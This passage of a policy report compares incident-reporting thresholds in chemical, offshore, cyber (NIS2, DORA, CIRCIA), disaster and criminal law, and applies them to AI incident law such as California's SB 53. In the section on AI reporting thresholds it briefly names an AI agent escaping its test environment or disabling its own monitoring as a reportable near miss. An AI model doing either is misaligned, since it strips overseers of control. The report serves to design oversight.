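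| US chemical plant | enough, if the hospital formally admits either worker | too little | yes |
| US gas pipeline | enough, if the hospital formally admits either worker | enough | yes |
| US ship | enough, if either worker needs more than first aid and is unfit for duty | enough | yes |
| US fixed offshore platform | enough only if either worker is incapacitated for more than 72 hours | enough | yes |
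| US railroad | not needed | enough | yes |
| US aircraft | not serious, since the stay is under 48 hours | depends on which parts it affects | depends on the damage |

The Chemical Safety Board counts an injury only if it leads to death or "inpatient hospitalization", which means a formal admission. American hospitals often keep patients overnight for observation without admitting them. If both workers spent their 30 hours in the hospital under observation, the chemical plant would not have to report the explosion to the board.

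The board had proposed a broader definition, modeled on the one employers use to record workplace injuries. Companies objected that it would generate thousands of reports a year. The board thought this was greatly exaggerated but narrowed the definition anyway, partly because its own estimate of 200 reports a year had counted only deaths and hospitalizations.

Whether the accident must be notified under the Seveso Directive depends just as much on where the damage occurs. If the 900,000 dollars of damage had been to neighboring shops, it would have exceeded the 500,000-euro threshold for damage outside the site, and the accident would have been notifiable.

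### Accidents that go unreported

The same rulemaking provides the best evidence on missing reports. The Chemical Safety Board had compiled a list, mostly from news coverage, of 1,923 chemical accidents from 2009 to mid-2019 that each involved a death or hospitalization. It found matching reports at the National Response Center, the federal hotline for spills and releases, for only 253 of them, or 13 percent. In 61 percent of those 253 cases, the board had already heard about the accident from the media.

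Much of this gap probably broke no law, because some of the laws behind the hotline require a call only when a release exceeds a set quantity. A smaller release can kill someone and still not have to be reported. The 13 percent figure is therefore not a compliance rate, but it is still a serious argument against using quantity released as the only reporting test.

The board's own rule took effect in 2020, thirty years after Congress ordered one and a year after a court enforced the order. The board expected about 200 reports a year. According to Construction Reporter's *Future of Chemical Safety Board Appears Uncertain Heading into 2026* (2025), it received 586 in five years, or about 117 a year. Some companies may be ignoring the rule, or there may have been fewer accidents, since the board's earlier count varied between 113 and 291 a year. Comparing the new reports with news coverage, as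 the board did before, would help to show which.

Near misses are harder to count. The European database records 24 over four years, almost certainly a small fraction of those that occurred at 11,000 hazardous sites. The Chemical Safety Board doubts that it has the power to require reports of near misses, because its statute covers only death, serious injury and substantial property damage. It acknowledged that a large release of hydrofluoric acid that hurt nobody could go unreported.

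In 2008 the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon suffered flooding and a total loss of power. An American rig would have had to report both, but Deepwater Horizon flew a foreign flag and came under a shorter list of reportable events that included neither. In April 2010 an explosion on the rig killed 11 people and caused the largest oil spill in US history. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, investigators concluded that reports of the 2008 incidents would probably have exposed a systemic failure in the rig's work permit system, though this doesn't establish that the reports would have prevented the explosion. In July 2026 the Coast Guard extended the longer list for American rigs to foreign floating rigs.

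### Reporting thresholds for AI

A threshold of 50 deaths would be useless for this kind of learning. All the accidents in the Commission's four-year count together killed 40 people, so none would have met it. SB 53's separate duty to report a loss of control that injures even one person is much closer to the practice in older laws. The act would also benefit from defining "serious injury", a term it uses in its 50-person threshold. If an AI-assisted chemical attack put 60 people in hospital for 30 hours each, all 60 could have serious injuries under the Chemical Safety Board's definition, but none would under the aviation definition if nobody had a fracture, burn or organ damage. Legislators could copy either, though a definition written for aircraft accidents would fit psychological harm from a chatbot badly. For near misses, aviation's list of specific events is a better model than Seveso's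 "technical interest" criterion, which leaves too much to the judgment of whoever would have to report. An AI list could include an agent getting out of its test environment or disabling its own monitoring, whether or not anyone is hurt. The list would need frequent revision, so the statute should let an agency revise it.

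## Classifying cyber incidents under NIS2 and DORA

A faulty software update can stop a million people from paying their bills without killing anyone or damaging property, so it would not meet most of the reporting thresholds for factory accidents. Two EU laws from 2022 have thresholds written for this kind of harm. The NIS2 directive covers the security of networks and information systems in important sectors, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers 20 types of financial firm. Under both, as under SB 53, the company makes the first judgment about whether an incident is reportable, but the criteria are far more detailed than SB 53's.

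### The NIS2 test

Companies under NIS2 must notify an authority of "significant" incidents. For cloud services, search engines and other digital providers, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) defines that word. An incident is significant if it meets any one of these criteria:

- a direct financial loss to the provider of more than 500,000 euros or 5 percent of its turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is lower
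- the theft of the provider's trade secrets
- a person's death
- considerable damage to a person's health
- a successful and apparently malicious intrusion that could cause severe operational disruption
- a limit specific to the type of service

An incident that is "capable of causing" the financial loss, theft, death or damage to health also counts, so the rule covers some near misses.

The 5 percent figure sets the threshold only for companies with a turnover below 10 million euros. A hosting company with sales of 4 million euros must report a loss above 200,000 euros. The calculation includes overtime, legal advice, lost revenue and compensation to customers, but not fines or later upgrades. It covers only the provider's own losses. If an outage costs a factory 3 million euros and its contract entitles it to 20,000 euros in compensation, only the 20,000 counts toward the provider's loss.

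The service-specific limits mostly use minutes of outage and shares of users. In the table, "5 percent of users" means more than 5 percent of the service's users in the EU or more than 1 million of them, whichever is smaller.

| Service | Complete outage | Slow or partly working service |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name lookup (DNS) | more than 30 minutes | average response above 10 seconds for more than 1 hour |
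| Registry for a top-level domain such as .fr | any length | average response above 10 seconds for more than 1 hour |
| Cloud, content delivery, managed IT services | more than 30 minutes | 5 percent of users for more than 1 hour |
| Data center | any length | more than 1 hour |
| Online marketplace, search engine, social network | 5 percent of users, any length | 5 percent of users, any length |

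The 1 million figure applies once a service has 20 million users. A search engine with 200 million EU users therefore crosses the limit when an outage affects just over 0.5 percent of them.

The threshold in the last row produces odd results because it has no minimum duration. The European Commission gives image search as an example of a function whose loss makes a service partly unavailable. Read literally, a five-minute failure of image search for 6 percent of a search engine's users is a significant incident, while a cloud service can go down completely for 25 minutes without reaching its outage limit. Scheduled maintenance never counts as a significant incident.

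Any compromise of data related to a cloud service is significant if the provider suspects a malicious act. An accidental compromise is significant only if it affects 5 percent of users, on the same definition.

### The DORA test

DORA uses the term "major" for a reportable incident. A financial firm decides whether an incident is major by following a procedure in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024):

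1. Check whether the incident affected a critical service. It did if it hit systems that support critical or important functions, if it hit a service that needs authorization or is under supervision, or if a malicious intruder got into the firm's systems. If none of these is true, the incident is not major.
2. Check whether a malicious intruder gained access that may lead to a loss of data. If so, the incident is major, whatever it cost.
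3. Otherwise, count how many of the six thresholds below the incident meets. Two are enough to make it major.

| Criterion | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Clients, counterparties and transactions | more than 10 percent of the service's clients, or more than 100,000 of them; more than 30 percent of counterparties; more than 10 percent of average daily transactions by number or value; or any especially important client or counterparty |
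| Reputation | media coverage, repeated complaints, a likely breach of regulatory requirements, or a likely loss of clients that materially affects the business |
| Duration | more than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours of downtime in a service that supports a critical or important function |
| Geography | an impact in two or more member states |
| Data | an effect on data that harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements |
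| Cost | more than 100,000 euros |

Everything in the first row counts as one threshold, so an outage that hits 40 percent of a bank's clients and 40 percent of its transactions still needs to meet another criterion. Another is usually easy to meet because the criteria overlap. A long outage tends to be expensive and to attract complaints and press coverage.

The intrusion rule has a drafting flaw. It applies only to access "not covered by" the ordinary data threshold, which an intrusion meets if it harms the firm's business through its data. Read literally, the rule makes an intrusion that might lead to data loss automatically major, while one that has already done serious harm must meet a second threshold. A supervisor would presumably ignore the literal reading, because the regulation's introduction says that malicious access to critical systems should always count as major. An intrusion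 that has done serious harm would almost certainly meet a second threshold anyway.

Firms may also report significant cyber threats that have not yet caused an incident, but this is voluntary.

### One outage under both laws

Suppose a cloud provider with 3 million users in the EU and a turnover of 40 million euros installs a faulty update. The service is very slow for 120,000 users for 90 minutes, and the provider loses 300,000 euros. One of its customers is a bank, whose payment app stops working for 40,000 of its 500,000 clients. After the cloud service recovers, the bank takes another 45 minutes to process the delayed payments. The bank loses 60,000 euros, all the affected clients are in one country, and a local newspaper reports the outage.

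| Test | Measured | Limit | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2, provider's loss | €300,000 | €500,000 (5 percent of turnover would be €2 million) | no |
| NIS2, slow service | 120,000 users for 90 minutes | 150,000 users for 1 hour | no |
| DORA, clients | 8 percent, or 40,000 | 10 percent, or 100,000 | no |
| DORA, downtime | 2 hours 15 minutes | 2 hours | yes |
| DORA, cost | €60,000 | €100,000 | no |
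| DORA, geography | one country | two countries | no |
| DORA, reputation | newspaper report | any media coverage | yes |

Payment services need authorization, so the outage affected a critical service. It also meets two of the other thresholds, so the bank must report it. The downtime exceeds two hours only because DORA counts the time needed to clear the backlog.

The cloud provider doesn't have to report the outage, although its update caused it. It would have to if one of the slow services belonged to an ambulance dispatcher, because the incident would then be capable of causing a death. The bank does have to report the outage, but without the newspaper article or repeated complaints, it would meet only the downtime threshold and wouldn't have to.

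### Adding up incidents with the same cause

A company could suffer the same failure every few weeks and stay under the thresholds each time. Both laws therefore treat recurring incidents as one if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and are serious enough when taken together.

Under NIS2, repeated incidents that are not significant individually can count together as one significant incident only under the financial test. For example, suppose a faulty update slows a cloud service and costs 300,000 euros, then slows it again two months later and costs another 250,000 euros. The combined loss of 550,000 euros meets the test, so the two count as one significant incident. The percentages of users affected are not added together, so two incidents that each affect 4 percent of users never count as 8 percent.

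DORA applies its whole procedure to the combined incidents. Two outages of 75 minutes that cost a bank 60,000 euros each would total 150 minutes and 120,000 euros, which meets two thresholds. This assumes that the bank should add the minutes together, which the regulation implies but does not state. The regulation also gives no method for counting clients across incidents, so if the same 6 percent of clients lose service twice, the share could be 6 percent or 12 percent.

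DORA requires firms to check for recurring incidents every month. It exempts microenterprises and some other small firms from this check, since a monthly search through minor faults would be a heavy burden for them.

### Where the figures came from

The three European supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, drafted the DORA thresholds in consultation with the European Central Bank and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. They also consulted the public and took advice from industry stakeholder groups. According to the introduction to the European Commission's regulation, the authorities aligned the criteria with earlier reporting rules, including guidelines for payment firms, to give firms already reporting incidents some continuity.

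The introduction explains why the thresholds take the form they do, but it gives no calculation behind the 10 percent, the two hours or the cost threshold of 100,000 euros. Percentages keep the test proportionate for small firms, and the limit of 100,000 clients catches incidents at large firms that affect many people but only a small share of clients. The intrusion rule exists because a break-in may meet few of the other criteria at first, even if it later leads to a serious leak. The cost threshold, unlike the client threshold, is not adjusted for a firm's size, so a large bank could reach it through overtime and consultants' fees for a fairly ordinary fault.

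The final text adopted by the Commission narrowed NIS2's intrusion criterion by adding a condition that the intrusion must be capable of causing severe operational disruption, according to A&O Shearman's *EU digital providers under NIS2 get final implementing regulation on cybersecurity*. Without this condition, a provider would have had to report every successful malicious intrusion, even one confined to a test server that no customer used.

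### Reports since 2025

DORA's reporting duty has applied since January 2025. Financial firms reported 3,383 major incidents that year, an average of 0.18 per firm, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT related incidents* (2026). Those figures imply about 19,000 firms. On average, a financial firm files roughly 90 times as many reports as a chemical site does under Seveso III.

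About 10 percent of the incidents were related to cybersecurity, according to ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents*. System failures and external events caused most of the rest. The combination of ordinary thresholds must therefore produce far more reports than the intrusion rule.

The total also overstates the number of separate failures, because each firm reports the effects on its own services. Reports rose sharply in February 2025, and nocash.ro attributes this partly to an outage of TARGET2, a payment system that many European banks share. About a third of the incidents (1,056) had cross-border effects.

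Most reports came from banks and payment firms. The authorities warned against concluding that these firms are unusually vulnerable, according to GRC Report's *DORA's First Incident Report Reveals a Financial System Tied Together*. Many had already reported incidents under the earlier payment rules and probably have more practice. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, now receives notably more reports than it did under those rules, partly because more kinds of firm have to report, according to Mondaq's *BaFin publishes its 2026 risks in focus*. The law firm Pillsbury also points out that reporting practices are inconsistent across the EU, which makes comparisons between countries doubtful. The authorities plan to improve the data.

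A German financial-industry paper, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2509260008*, asks for changes to both the definition of a major incident and the materiality thresholds. According to A&O Shearman's *ESAs 2025 report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026), the authorities have said that the 2025 total of major incidents does not indicate structural weakness, because the direct impact on clients and transactions was generally limited. That limited impact also supports the complaint that "major" covers too much. The best defense of the low thresholds is that supervisors need to hear about an incident before its impact is large if they are to stop problems from spreading between firms.

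### A single reporting channel

One incident can require reports under several EU laws, each with its own form and recipient. In November 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus package, the Commission proposed a single portal, run by ENISA, for reports under NIS2, DORA, the GDPR and several other laws. The portal would simplify filing but not classification. NIS2's triggers, content requirements and deadlines would stay the same, as Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains.

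The industry association DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the portal but argued in *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026) that simplification had to go further and that the portal should also cover incidents under the EU's AI Act. The Commission's proposal had left those incidents out, according to Telefónica's *Regulatory Simplification*.

Other critics opposed a central system altogether. CENTR, which represents national domain registries, argued that it could harm operators' relationship with their national authorities and would mainly help a limited number of companies, most of them based outside the EU. In *EU proposes single entry point for cyber incident reporting*, the law firm Slaughter and May reported concerns that ENISA would hold sensitive reports and that the portal could become a single point of failure.

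The member states sided with the critics in their negotiating position of October 21, 2026, which replaces the central portal with one entry point in each country and an EU-level information point, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). In late October, the European Parliament still had to agree its own position before negotiations could start. ENISA already runs a central platform under a separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act. Makers of digital products have used it since September 11, 2026 to report severe incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, as Business Quarter's *EU cyber reporting rules enter force* (2026) describes.

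### The American proposal

The United States plans to define reportable incidents with adjectives instead of numbers. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) of 2022 requires operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has to define the details. Its proposed definition, as Bright Defense's *CISA Advances CIRCIA Reporting Rule Toward 2026 Deadline* summarizes it, covers four kinds of incident:

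- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability
- a serious impact on safety or operational resilience
- a disruption of business or industrial operations
- unauthorized access through a cloud provider, a managed service provider, a company that hosts data, or a compromised supplier

If an attacker caused the bank's outage of 2 hours and 15 minutes, the bank could compare it with DORA's two-hour limit. Under CISA's proposal, the bank would have to judge whether the loss of availability was "substantial". This wording avoids the odd results of a limit at exactly two hours, but two banks could reach different answers about the same outage. Unlike the others, the last item on the list depends on how the intruder got in, not on how much harm followed.

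Companies objected that the definition would flood CISA with reports of low-impact incidents, as *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) recounts. CISA responded by holding public meetings in 2026, where many participants also asked it to stop using company size to decide who must report. Officials asked for concrete suggestions but did not commit to narrowing the rule's scope, according to Covington's *CISA town halls signal key cyber rule changes ahead* (2026).

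CISA has repeatedly missed its own target dates for the rule. In August 2025 it expected to finish by May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025). By July 2026 it was aiming for September, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026), but in September the definition was still a proposal.

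### Combined criteria for AI incidents

Combined criteria would fill a gap in the AI laws. If an AI agent stopped 2 million people from making payments for a day, it might kill nobody and damage no property, so the incident could fall outside SB 53's 50-person and billion-dollar thresholds. Under DORA, the number of clients and the downtime would be enough to make it major. A recurring-incident rule would also help with the year-long campaign of linked attacks that SB 53 probably no longer covers. If the attacks injured 120 people at a steady rate, any six-month period would include about 60 of them, which is above the 50-person threshold. But "same root cause" would need a narrower meaning for AI, since almost anything that goes wrong with a model could be blamed on the model. The user percentages would also be hard to apply, because an AI developer, unlike a bank that knows its clients,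 may never learn whom its model has harmed. The test is complex and has produced thousands of reports, many about incidents with limited effects, so it is better suited to deciding what developers must report than to defining a catastrophe.

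## Death counts in criminal law, emergency medicine and safety regulation

A death count is much simpler to apply than DORA's combination of clients, hours and costs. The thresholds vary widely because they serve different purposes. The FBI can help a local police force once three people have died, and an international database includes a flood once ten have died. Britain's safety regulator limits how likely an industrial accident that kills 50 people may be.

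### Three killed, four killed or four shot

U.S. Congress' *Investigative Assistance for Violent Crimes Act*, which became law in January 2013, defines "mass killings" as three or more killings in a single incident. The act allows federal agents to help investigate such killings when state or local police ask them to, but it creates no crime or penalty. According to the House Judiciary Committee's *Investigative Assistance for Violent Crimes Act of 2011* (2011), the FBI was already doing this without specific authority, and its agents risked acting outside the scope of their employment.

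The number three matters little even for that purpose, because the act also covers attempted mass killings and violent acts in public places, regardless of how many people die.

The definition's figure of three was already in the House committee's text in July 2011, more than a year before the school shooting in Newtown, Connecticut, on December 14, 2012. The Senate took up the bill three days after the shooting (Congressional Record, 2012), and the Congressional Research Service's *Mass Murder with Firearms* presents the definition as a response to the shooting. The House committee held no hearings on the bill, and its report gives no reason for choosing three.

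The FBI had used a threshold of four victims since the 1980s. Its criminal profilers sorted murders into double homicides, triple homicides and mass murders, which had four or more victims in one event. They designed these categories to help investigators understand offenders, not to produce statistics. The profilers' scheme classes three murders in one event as a triple homicide, but the statute counts them as a mass killing.

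Both numbers are now used for other purposes. Mother Jones magazine lowered its threshold from four deaths to three in 2013 to match the statute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How to Define Mass Shootings* (2024), while the Associated Press and USA Today kept four. In 2022 Congress used three again, this time to define the mass shootings after which police officers and firefighters can claim benefits for psychological trauma. The research service found no research-based reason to prefer any particular number of deaths.

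Counting people shot instead of people killed makes a far larger difference. Axios' *Mass killings in U.S. fall to nearly two-decade low* (2025) gives figures from two databases for 2025 up to the start of December.

| Database | What counts | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Associated Press, USA Today and Northeastern University | four or more people killed within 24 hours, by any means | 17 |
| Gun Violence Archive | four or more people shot, whether or not anyone dies | 381 |

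Neither database counts the attacker as a victim. Only 14 of the 17 mass killings involved guns, so for gun attacks the ratio is about 27 to 1. The shooting at Annunciation Catholic Church in Minneapolis killed two children and wounded many others, but it does not count as a mass killing. The archive's preliminary total for the whole year was 407, according to Xinhua's *Over 40,000 people shot in US in 2025* (2026).

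The choice of measure also affects the trend. In USA Today's *There's no mass shooting epidemic, but fear epidemic is real*, the manager of the mass-killing database wrote that mass killings had fallen by 60 percent in two years and mass shootings by nearly 40 percent.

Rules about the circumstances of a killing can affect a count as much as the minimum number of deaths. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States averaged about 31 mass murders a year with at least four victims each from 1999 to 2013. About 21 a year involved only guns, and 4.4 of those took place in public. Many mass killings happen at home, so a study of attacks on strangers would exclude most of these cases. The Rockefeller Institute of Government (2026) found 20 premeditated attacks on random people in public places in 2025, excluding gang violence and terrorism.

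Supporters of a death threshold argue that death and injury are different in kind, and that combining them makes the public more afraid than it should be. They also point out that a broader definition makes it harder to find every past case. The main objection is that a death threshold ignores wounded people whom hospitals must treat. Some criminologists would drop the minimum and count attacks by what the attacker intended. This would remove an element of luck, because whether a shooting kills three people or four can depend on how quickly an ambulance arrives.

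### Mass-casualty incidents and local capacity

Emergency medicine usually defines a mass-casualty incident as one in which patients' needs exceed what local services can provide. This is a relative threshold, meaning one that depends on population, income or capacity instead of a fixed amount. It suits the decision of whether to call for outside help and ration care in the meantime.

Suppose a bus crash injures 18 people, six of them critically. In a large city, 12 ambulances can reach the crash within 15 minutes, and three nearby hospitals have trauma teams. Each critical patient gets an ambulance at once, so the crash is probably not a mass-casualty incident. A rural county has three ambulances on duty, each able to carry one critical patient, and the nearest trauma center is an hour away. Three of the six critical patients would have to wait two hours for an ambulance to return, so the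 county needs help from its neighbors.

Emergency planners can turn such a judgment into tiers, so that a dispatcher can act on the first phone call. If the rural county's lowest tier began at 5 patients and the city's at 20, the same crash would activate only the rural plan, though both numbers could be sensible. But a fixed tier can't account for how many patients are critical or how many ambulances are free.

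Some authorities rely entirely on judgment to decide what counts as a major incident. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, has a special procedure for such incidents. Its staff consider whether the deaths, injuries or damage are more than HSE's normal out-of-hours response could handle, and how much media and political interest is likely. Most accidents that kill one person don't qualify, but HSE sets no number of deaths at which an accident automatically does.

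### What the EM-DAT disaster database leaves out

The Emergency Events Database, known as EM-DAT, also defines a disaster as an event that overwhelms local capacity. Its staff cannot assess the capacity of every district in the world, so they use simpler tests. Researchers at the University of Louvain in Belgium have run the database since 1988, and it has more than 27,000 records. According to EM-DAT's *Entry Criteria*, an event must meet at least one of these conditions:

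- at least 10 people dead or missing
- at least 100 people affected, injured or homeless
- a declaration of emergency or a call for international assistance

There are looser criteria for older events without reliable figures, such as being the worst disaster in a country.

These numbers can conflict with the definition they are meant to apply. RADIX's *EM-DAT and quantitative analysis* calls them arbitrary and gives the example of a lightning strike that kills 9 people in a village of 90. If the village copes with help from nearby and has no power to declare an emergency, the database would leave out the strike, even though it killed a tenth of the village, but would include an event that killed 10 people in a city of 10 million.

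*EM-DAT*, by Delforge, Wathelet and colleagues, compares the total deaths from disasters of different sizes. Disasters with fewer than 10 deaths account for far fewer deaths in total than those with 10 to 19, because a disaster below the 10-death cutoff enters the database only if it meets another condition. The low total therefore doesn't show that small disasters matter little. The United Nations has used a higher line, 30 deaths or 600 destroyed houses, to separate "intensive" disasters from smaller ones. IIED's *Extensive Risk Thematic Note* reports that UN analyses of data from more than 80 countries show that the smaller ones are important.

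Lowering the threshold would include more of these events but make trends less reliable, because news agencies and governments have become much better at covering disasters that kill a dozen people, whereas they have always noticed those that kill thousands. As Delforge and colleagues explain, better reporting of low-fatality events accounts for much of the apparent rise in disasters between the 1960s and the 2000s. EM-DAT's *Specific Biases* strongly recommends leaving out data from before 2000 when studying trends.

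A single number also works better for some hazards than for others. For epidemics, a threshold of 10 deaths or 100 people affected is often too low to be practical, and the database excludes pandemics. For heat waves, researchers often have to estimate deaths by comparing total deaths with the normal level, which requires good death records. Seven countries, among them Japan, India and the United States, account for about a third of the 275 heat waves recorded between 2000 and 2024. Sources also tend to report drownings in a flood more readily than later deaths from disease, which are sometimes more numerous.

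Even the recorded figures can be less exact than they look, because staff enter 2,000 when a source says only that "thousands" were affected. Economic damage, which is not an entry condition, appears in only about 20 percent of records. *The World's collective disaster memory must be preserved* (2026), an open letter published in March, warned that the database could close after losing its American funding.

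### Britain's limit of 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), from the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), combines a death threshold with a probability. It proposes that a single accident killing 50 or more people should be regarded as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The limit applies to any single major industrial activity, such as a chemical site, a cross-country pipeline or a railway line that carries dangerous goods.

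HSE divides risks into three regions: unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. It would normally rule out an unacceptable risk whatever the benefits. A tolerable risk may continue if the operator keeps it as low as reasonably practicable, and a broadly acceptable risk usually needs no further action. A site that meets the 50-death limit therefore still has to consider further precautions. The limit is a guideline, and HSE says people should interpret it with common sense.

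The regulator has separate limits for the risk to any one person, which are 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. These would miss some major accidents. Suppose a plant stands beside a town of 5,000 people, and each year there is a 1 in 5,000 chance of an explosion that kills 50 of them at random. Each resident's risk is

(1/5,000) × (50/5,000) = 1/500,000 a year.

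This is one-fiftieth of the individual limit for the public, yet the plant is exactly at the limit for multiple deaths.

The 50-death limit is one point on what engineers call an FN curve, which plots the frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. A regulator that wants to judge larger or smaller accidents has to extend the point into a line, for example with

F = (1/5,000) × (50/N)^a

where a determines how strongly the regulator objects to large accidents. If a is 1, an accident killing 500 people must be ten times rarer than one killing 50, so its limit is 1 in 50,000 a year. If a is 2, it must be a hundred times rarer, which gives 1 in 500,000. HSE gives the single point and refers readers elsewhere for methods of extending it.

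### From Canvey Island to a national criterion

The limit goes back to a dispute about oil refineries around Canvey Island, on the Thames east of London, where a cluster of hazardous installations stood near homes. In the 1970s, according to *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, there was a proposal to withdraw planning permission for another refinery in the area. That led to a study of the whole area's hazards, which HSE published in 1978.

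Parliament discussed the Canvey reports, and after safety improvements ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE based its general limit on that judgment. A government advisory committee on dangerous substances later endorsed the limit for the transport of hazardous goods. The passage that sets the limit contains no calculation leading from the Canvey estimates to 50 deaths and 1 in 5,000, but there is a record that ministers accepted the risk at a real place.

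Basing a national limit on one political decision is still questionable. Ministers were considering an area with existing industry that would have been expensive to close. HSE says the criterion may not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. It also acknowledges that FN curves have drawbacks and that there is no agreed way to weigh, for example, a child's death against an elderly person's.

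Another weakness is that the limit applies to each activity separately, whereas the Canvey study covered many installations together. If ten companies near the same town each had a 1 in 5,000 annual chance of such an accident, all ten would meet the limit, but the town's combined annual chance would be about 1 in 500. Risk estimates for a single site are also almost impossible to check, because even a plant with ten times the permitted risk would probably run for decades without a disaster.

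HSE uses stricter figures when it advises on new housing near chemical plants. It generally advises against a significant development if the individual risk of death is above 10 in a million a year, one-tenth of its general limit for the public. Refusing permission for new houses costs much less than altering an existing plant.

In 2007 HSE consulted on taking more account of the risk of multiple deaths in planning decisions, and it later began trials of this approach, according to UKOPA (2025), which represents pipeline operators. The basic framework is still in place. HSE (2025) says it is moving the framework to web pages and does not intend to change its principles.

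### A frequency for the 50 in AI law

SB 53 and HSE's criterion may share the figure of 50 by coincidence. The Assembly committee that cut SB 53's figure to 50 gave no reason, and American nuclear law has its own 50-person damage test. SB 53 also counts serious injuries as well as deaths, unlike HSE's criterion. More importantly, SB 53 sets no frequency. If one AI model has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing 60 deaths and another has a 1 in a million chance, the first is far above HSE's limit and the second far below it. Under SB 53, only the word "material" provides a basis for treating them differently. Copying HSE's 1 in 5,000 limit into AI law would be premature, because developers have no long record of comparable accidents to estimate frequencies from, and lawmakers would have to decide whether the limit applied to a model, a company or the whole industry. A better first step would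 be to require developers to publish their probability estimates, with the uncertainty, and to state the probability at which they treat a risk as material.

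## Damage measured against population or national income

A flood that washes out $2 million worth of roads can overwhelm a rural county but be routine for a large city. Two disaster-aid schemes account for this difference by using relative thresholds for compensation. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates federal disaster aid in the United States, compares public damage with a state's population. The European Union's Solidarity Fund compares total damage with a country's national income.

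### FEMA's per capita indicator

After a disaster, a governor can ask the president to declare a major disaster, and FEMA advises on whether the damage is more than the state can handle. One of the main forms of aid is Public Assistance, which pays for debris removal, emergency work and repairs to public buildings, roads and utilities. To judge a request for it, FEMA estimates the cost of that work and divides it by the state's population. The rule, eCFR's *Factors considered when evaluating a Governor's request for a major disaster declaration*, sets the comparison figure at 1 dollar per person and adjusts it every year for consumer prices. This figure is the per capita indicator. It rose from $1.94 to $2.01 on October 1, 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *FEMA Updates Floodplain Review Thresholds for Faster Disaster Aid* (2025), which lists the official notice. (Some commentary gives the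 earlier figure as $1.97, but the 3.4 percent increase would then have produced $2.04.)

Multiplying the indicator by the population gives the amount of damage a state must exceed. FEMA takes the population from the last ten-yearly census.

| Place | Population in 2020 | Line at $2.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Guam | 153,836 | $1,000,000 (the minimum) |
| Wyoming | 576,851 | $1,159,471 |
| Illinois | 12,812,508 | $25,753,141 |
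| California | 39,538,223 | $79,471,828 |

Guam's threshold comes from a separate minimum of $1 million. FEMA introduced this minimum in 1999 because it believed that even the least populous states could cover that much damage, and has never raised it. With the ordinary indicator at $2.01 per resident, the minimum affects only places with fewer than about 497,500 people. Wyoming, the least populous state, has more than that, so the minimum now affects only some US territories. For Guam, it works out to $6.50 per resident, more than three times the ordinary indicator.

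FEMA counts only public costs and subtracts any insurance that covered the damage or should have. Damage to homes falls under another program, Individual Assistance, for which FEMA compares the cost with the state's fiscal capacity. According to GAO, Congress's audit office, the higher that ratio is, the more likely FEMA is to recommend aid. FEMA therefore already uses a measure of income for one of its two main programs and relies mainly on population for the other.

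Reaching the threshold can greatly increase the federal aid a state receives, because after a declaration the federal government normally pays at least 75 percent of all eligible costs, including those below the threshold. If a storm does $1.15 million of public damage in Wyoming, the state would be expected to pay for all of it under the indicator. If the damage is $1.17 million, the state could receive about $880,000.

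A statewide average can also be low when local damage is severe. If a flood does $5 million of damage in a California county of 10,000 people, the damage is $500 per county resident but only 13 cents per Californian, about one-sixteenth of the statewide indicator. Under the regulation, FEMA therefore considers local impacts even when a state's damage is below that indicator. FEMA also uses a county indicator, $5.03 per resident since October 2026, to decide which counties a declaration should cover. It adjusts this indicator every year too, and published the previous adjustment in its *Notice of Adjustment of Countywide Per Capita Impact Indicator*.

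The law requires some flexibility of this kind. The Stafford Act, which governs federal disaster aid, bars FEMA from refusing aid "solely by virtue of an arithmetic formula or sliding scale", in the words that GAO quoted in 2001. Using the indicator alone might breach that ban, according to Congressional Research Service's *Will FEMA Recommend Public Assistance Following a Disaster?*

In practice the indicator still matters a lot. FEMA's *Cost of Assistance Estimates in the Disaster Declaration Process* (2020) reports that 494 of the 589 major disasters declared between 2005 and 2014, or 84 percent, exceeded the state's threshold. GAO's figure for the declarations it analyzed in 2012 was 99 percent. But both figures cover only successful requests, so neither shows how often a state that exceeds its threshold gets help.

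In 2026, Illinois exceeded its statewide damage threshold but was refused federal disaster aid. Szalinski (2026) reported in *Documents show state’s disaster request met FEMA’s threshold* that storms in August caused 27.6 million dollars of damage, when the threshold was 24.9 million. Four of the eight counties in the request met their local thresholds. FEMA had assessed the damage remotely and did not explain the refusal, which the governor appealed. The president may grant or refuse a request whether or not the damage meets the threshold.

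### How the dollar was chosen and then lost value

FEMA began using the indicator informally in 1986. It set the figure at 1 dollar per person, which it judged to be a reasonable share of average personal income for a state to contribute. That income was $11,687 in 1983, the latest year with data. A dollar per person was also close to 0.1 percent of what states spent from their general funds. Neither comparison measures what states had been able to pay for after earlier disasters, but FEMA's number has a recorded reason, unlike SB 53's thresholds of 50 people and 1 billion dollars.

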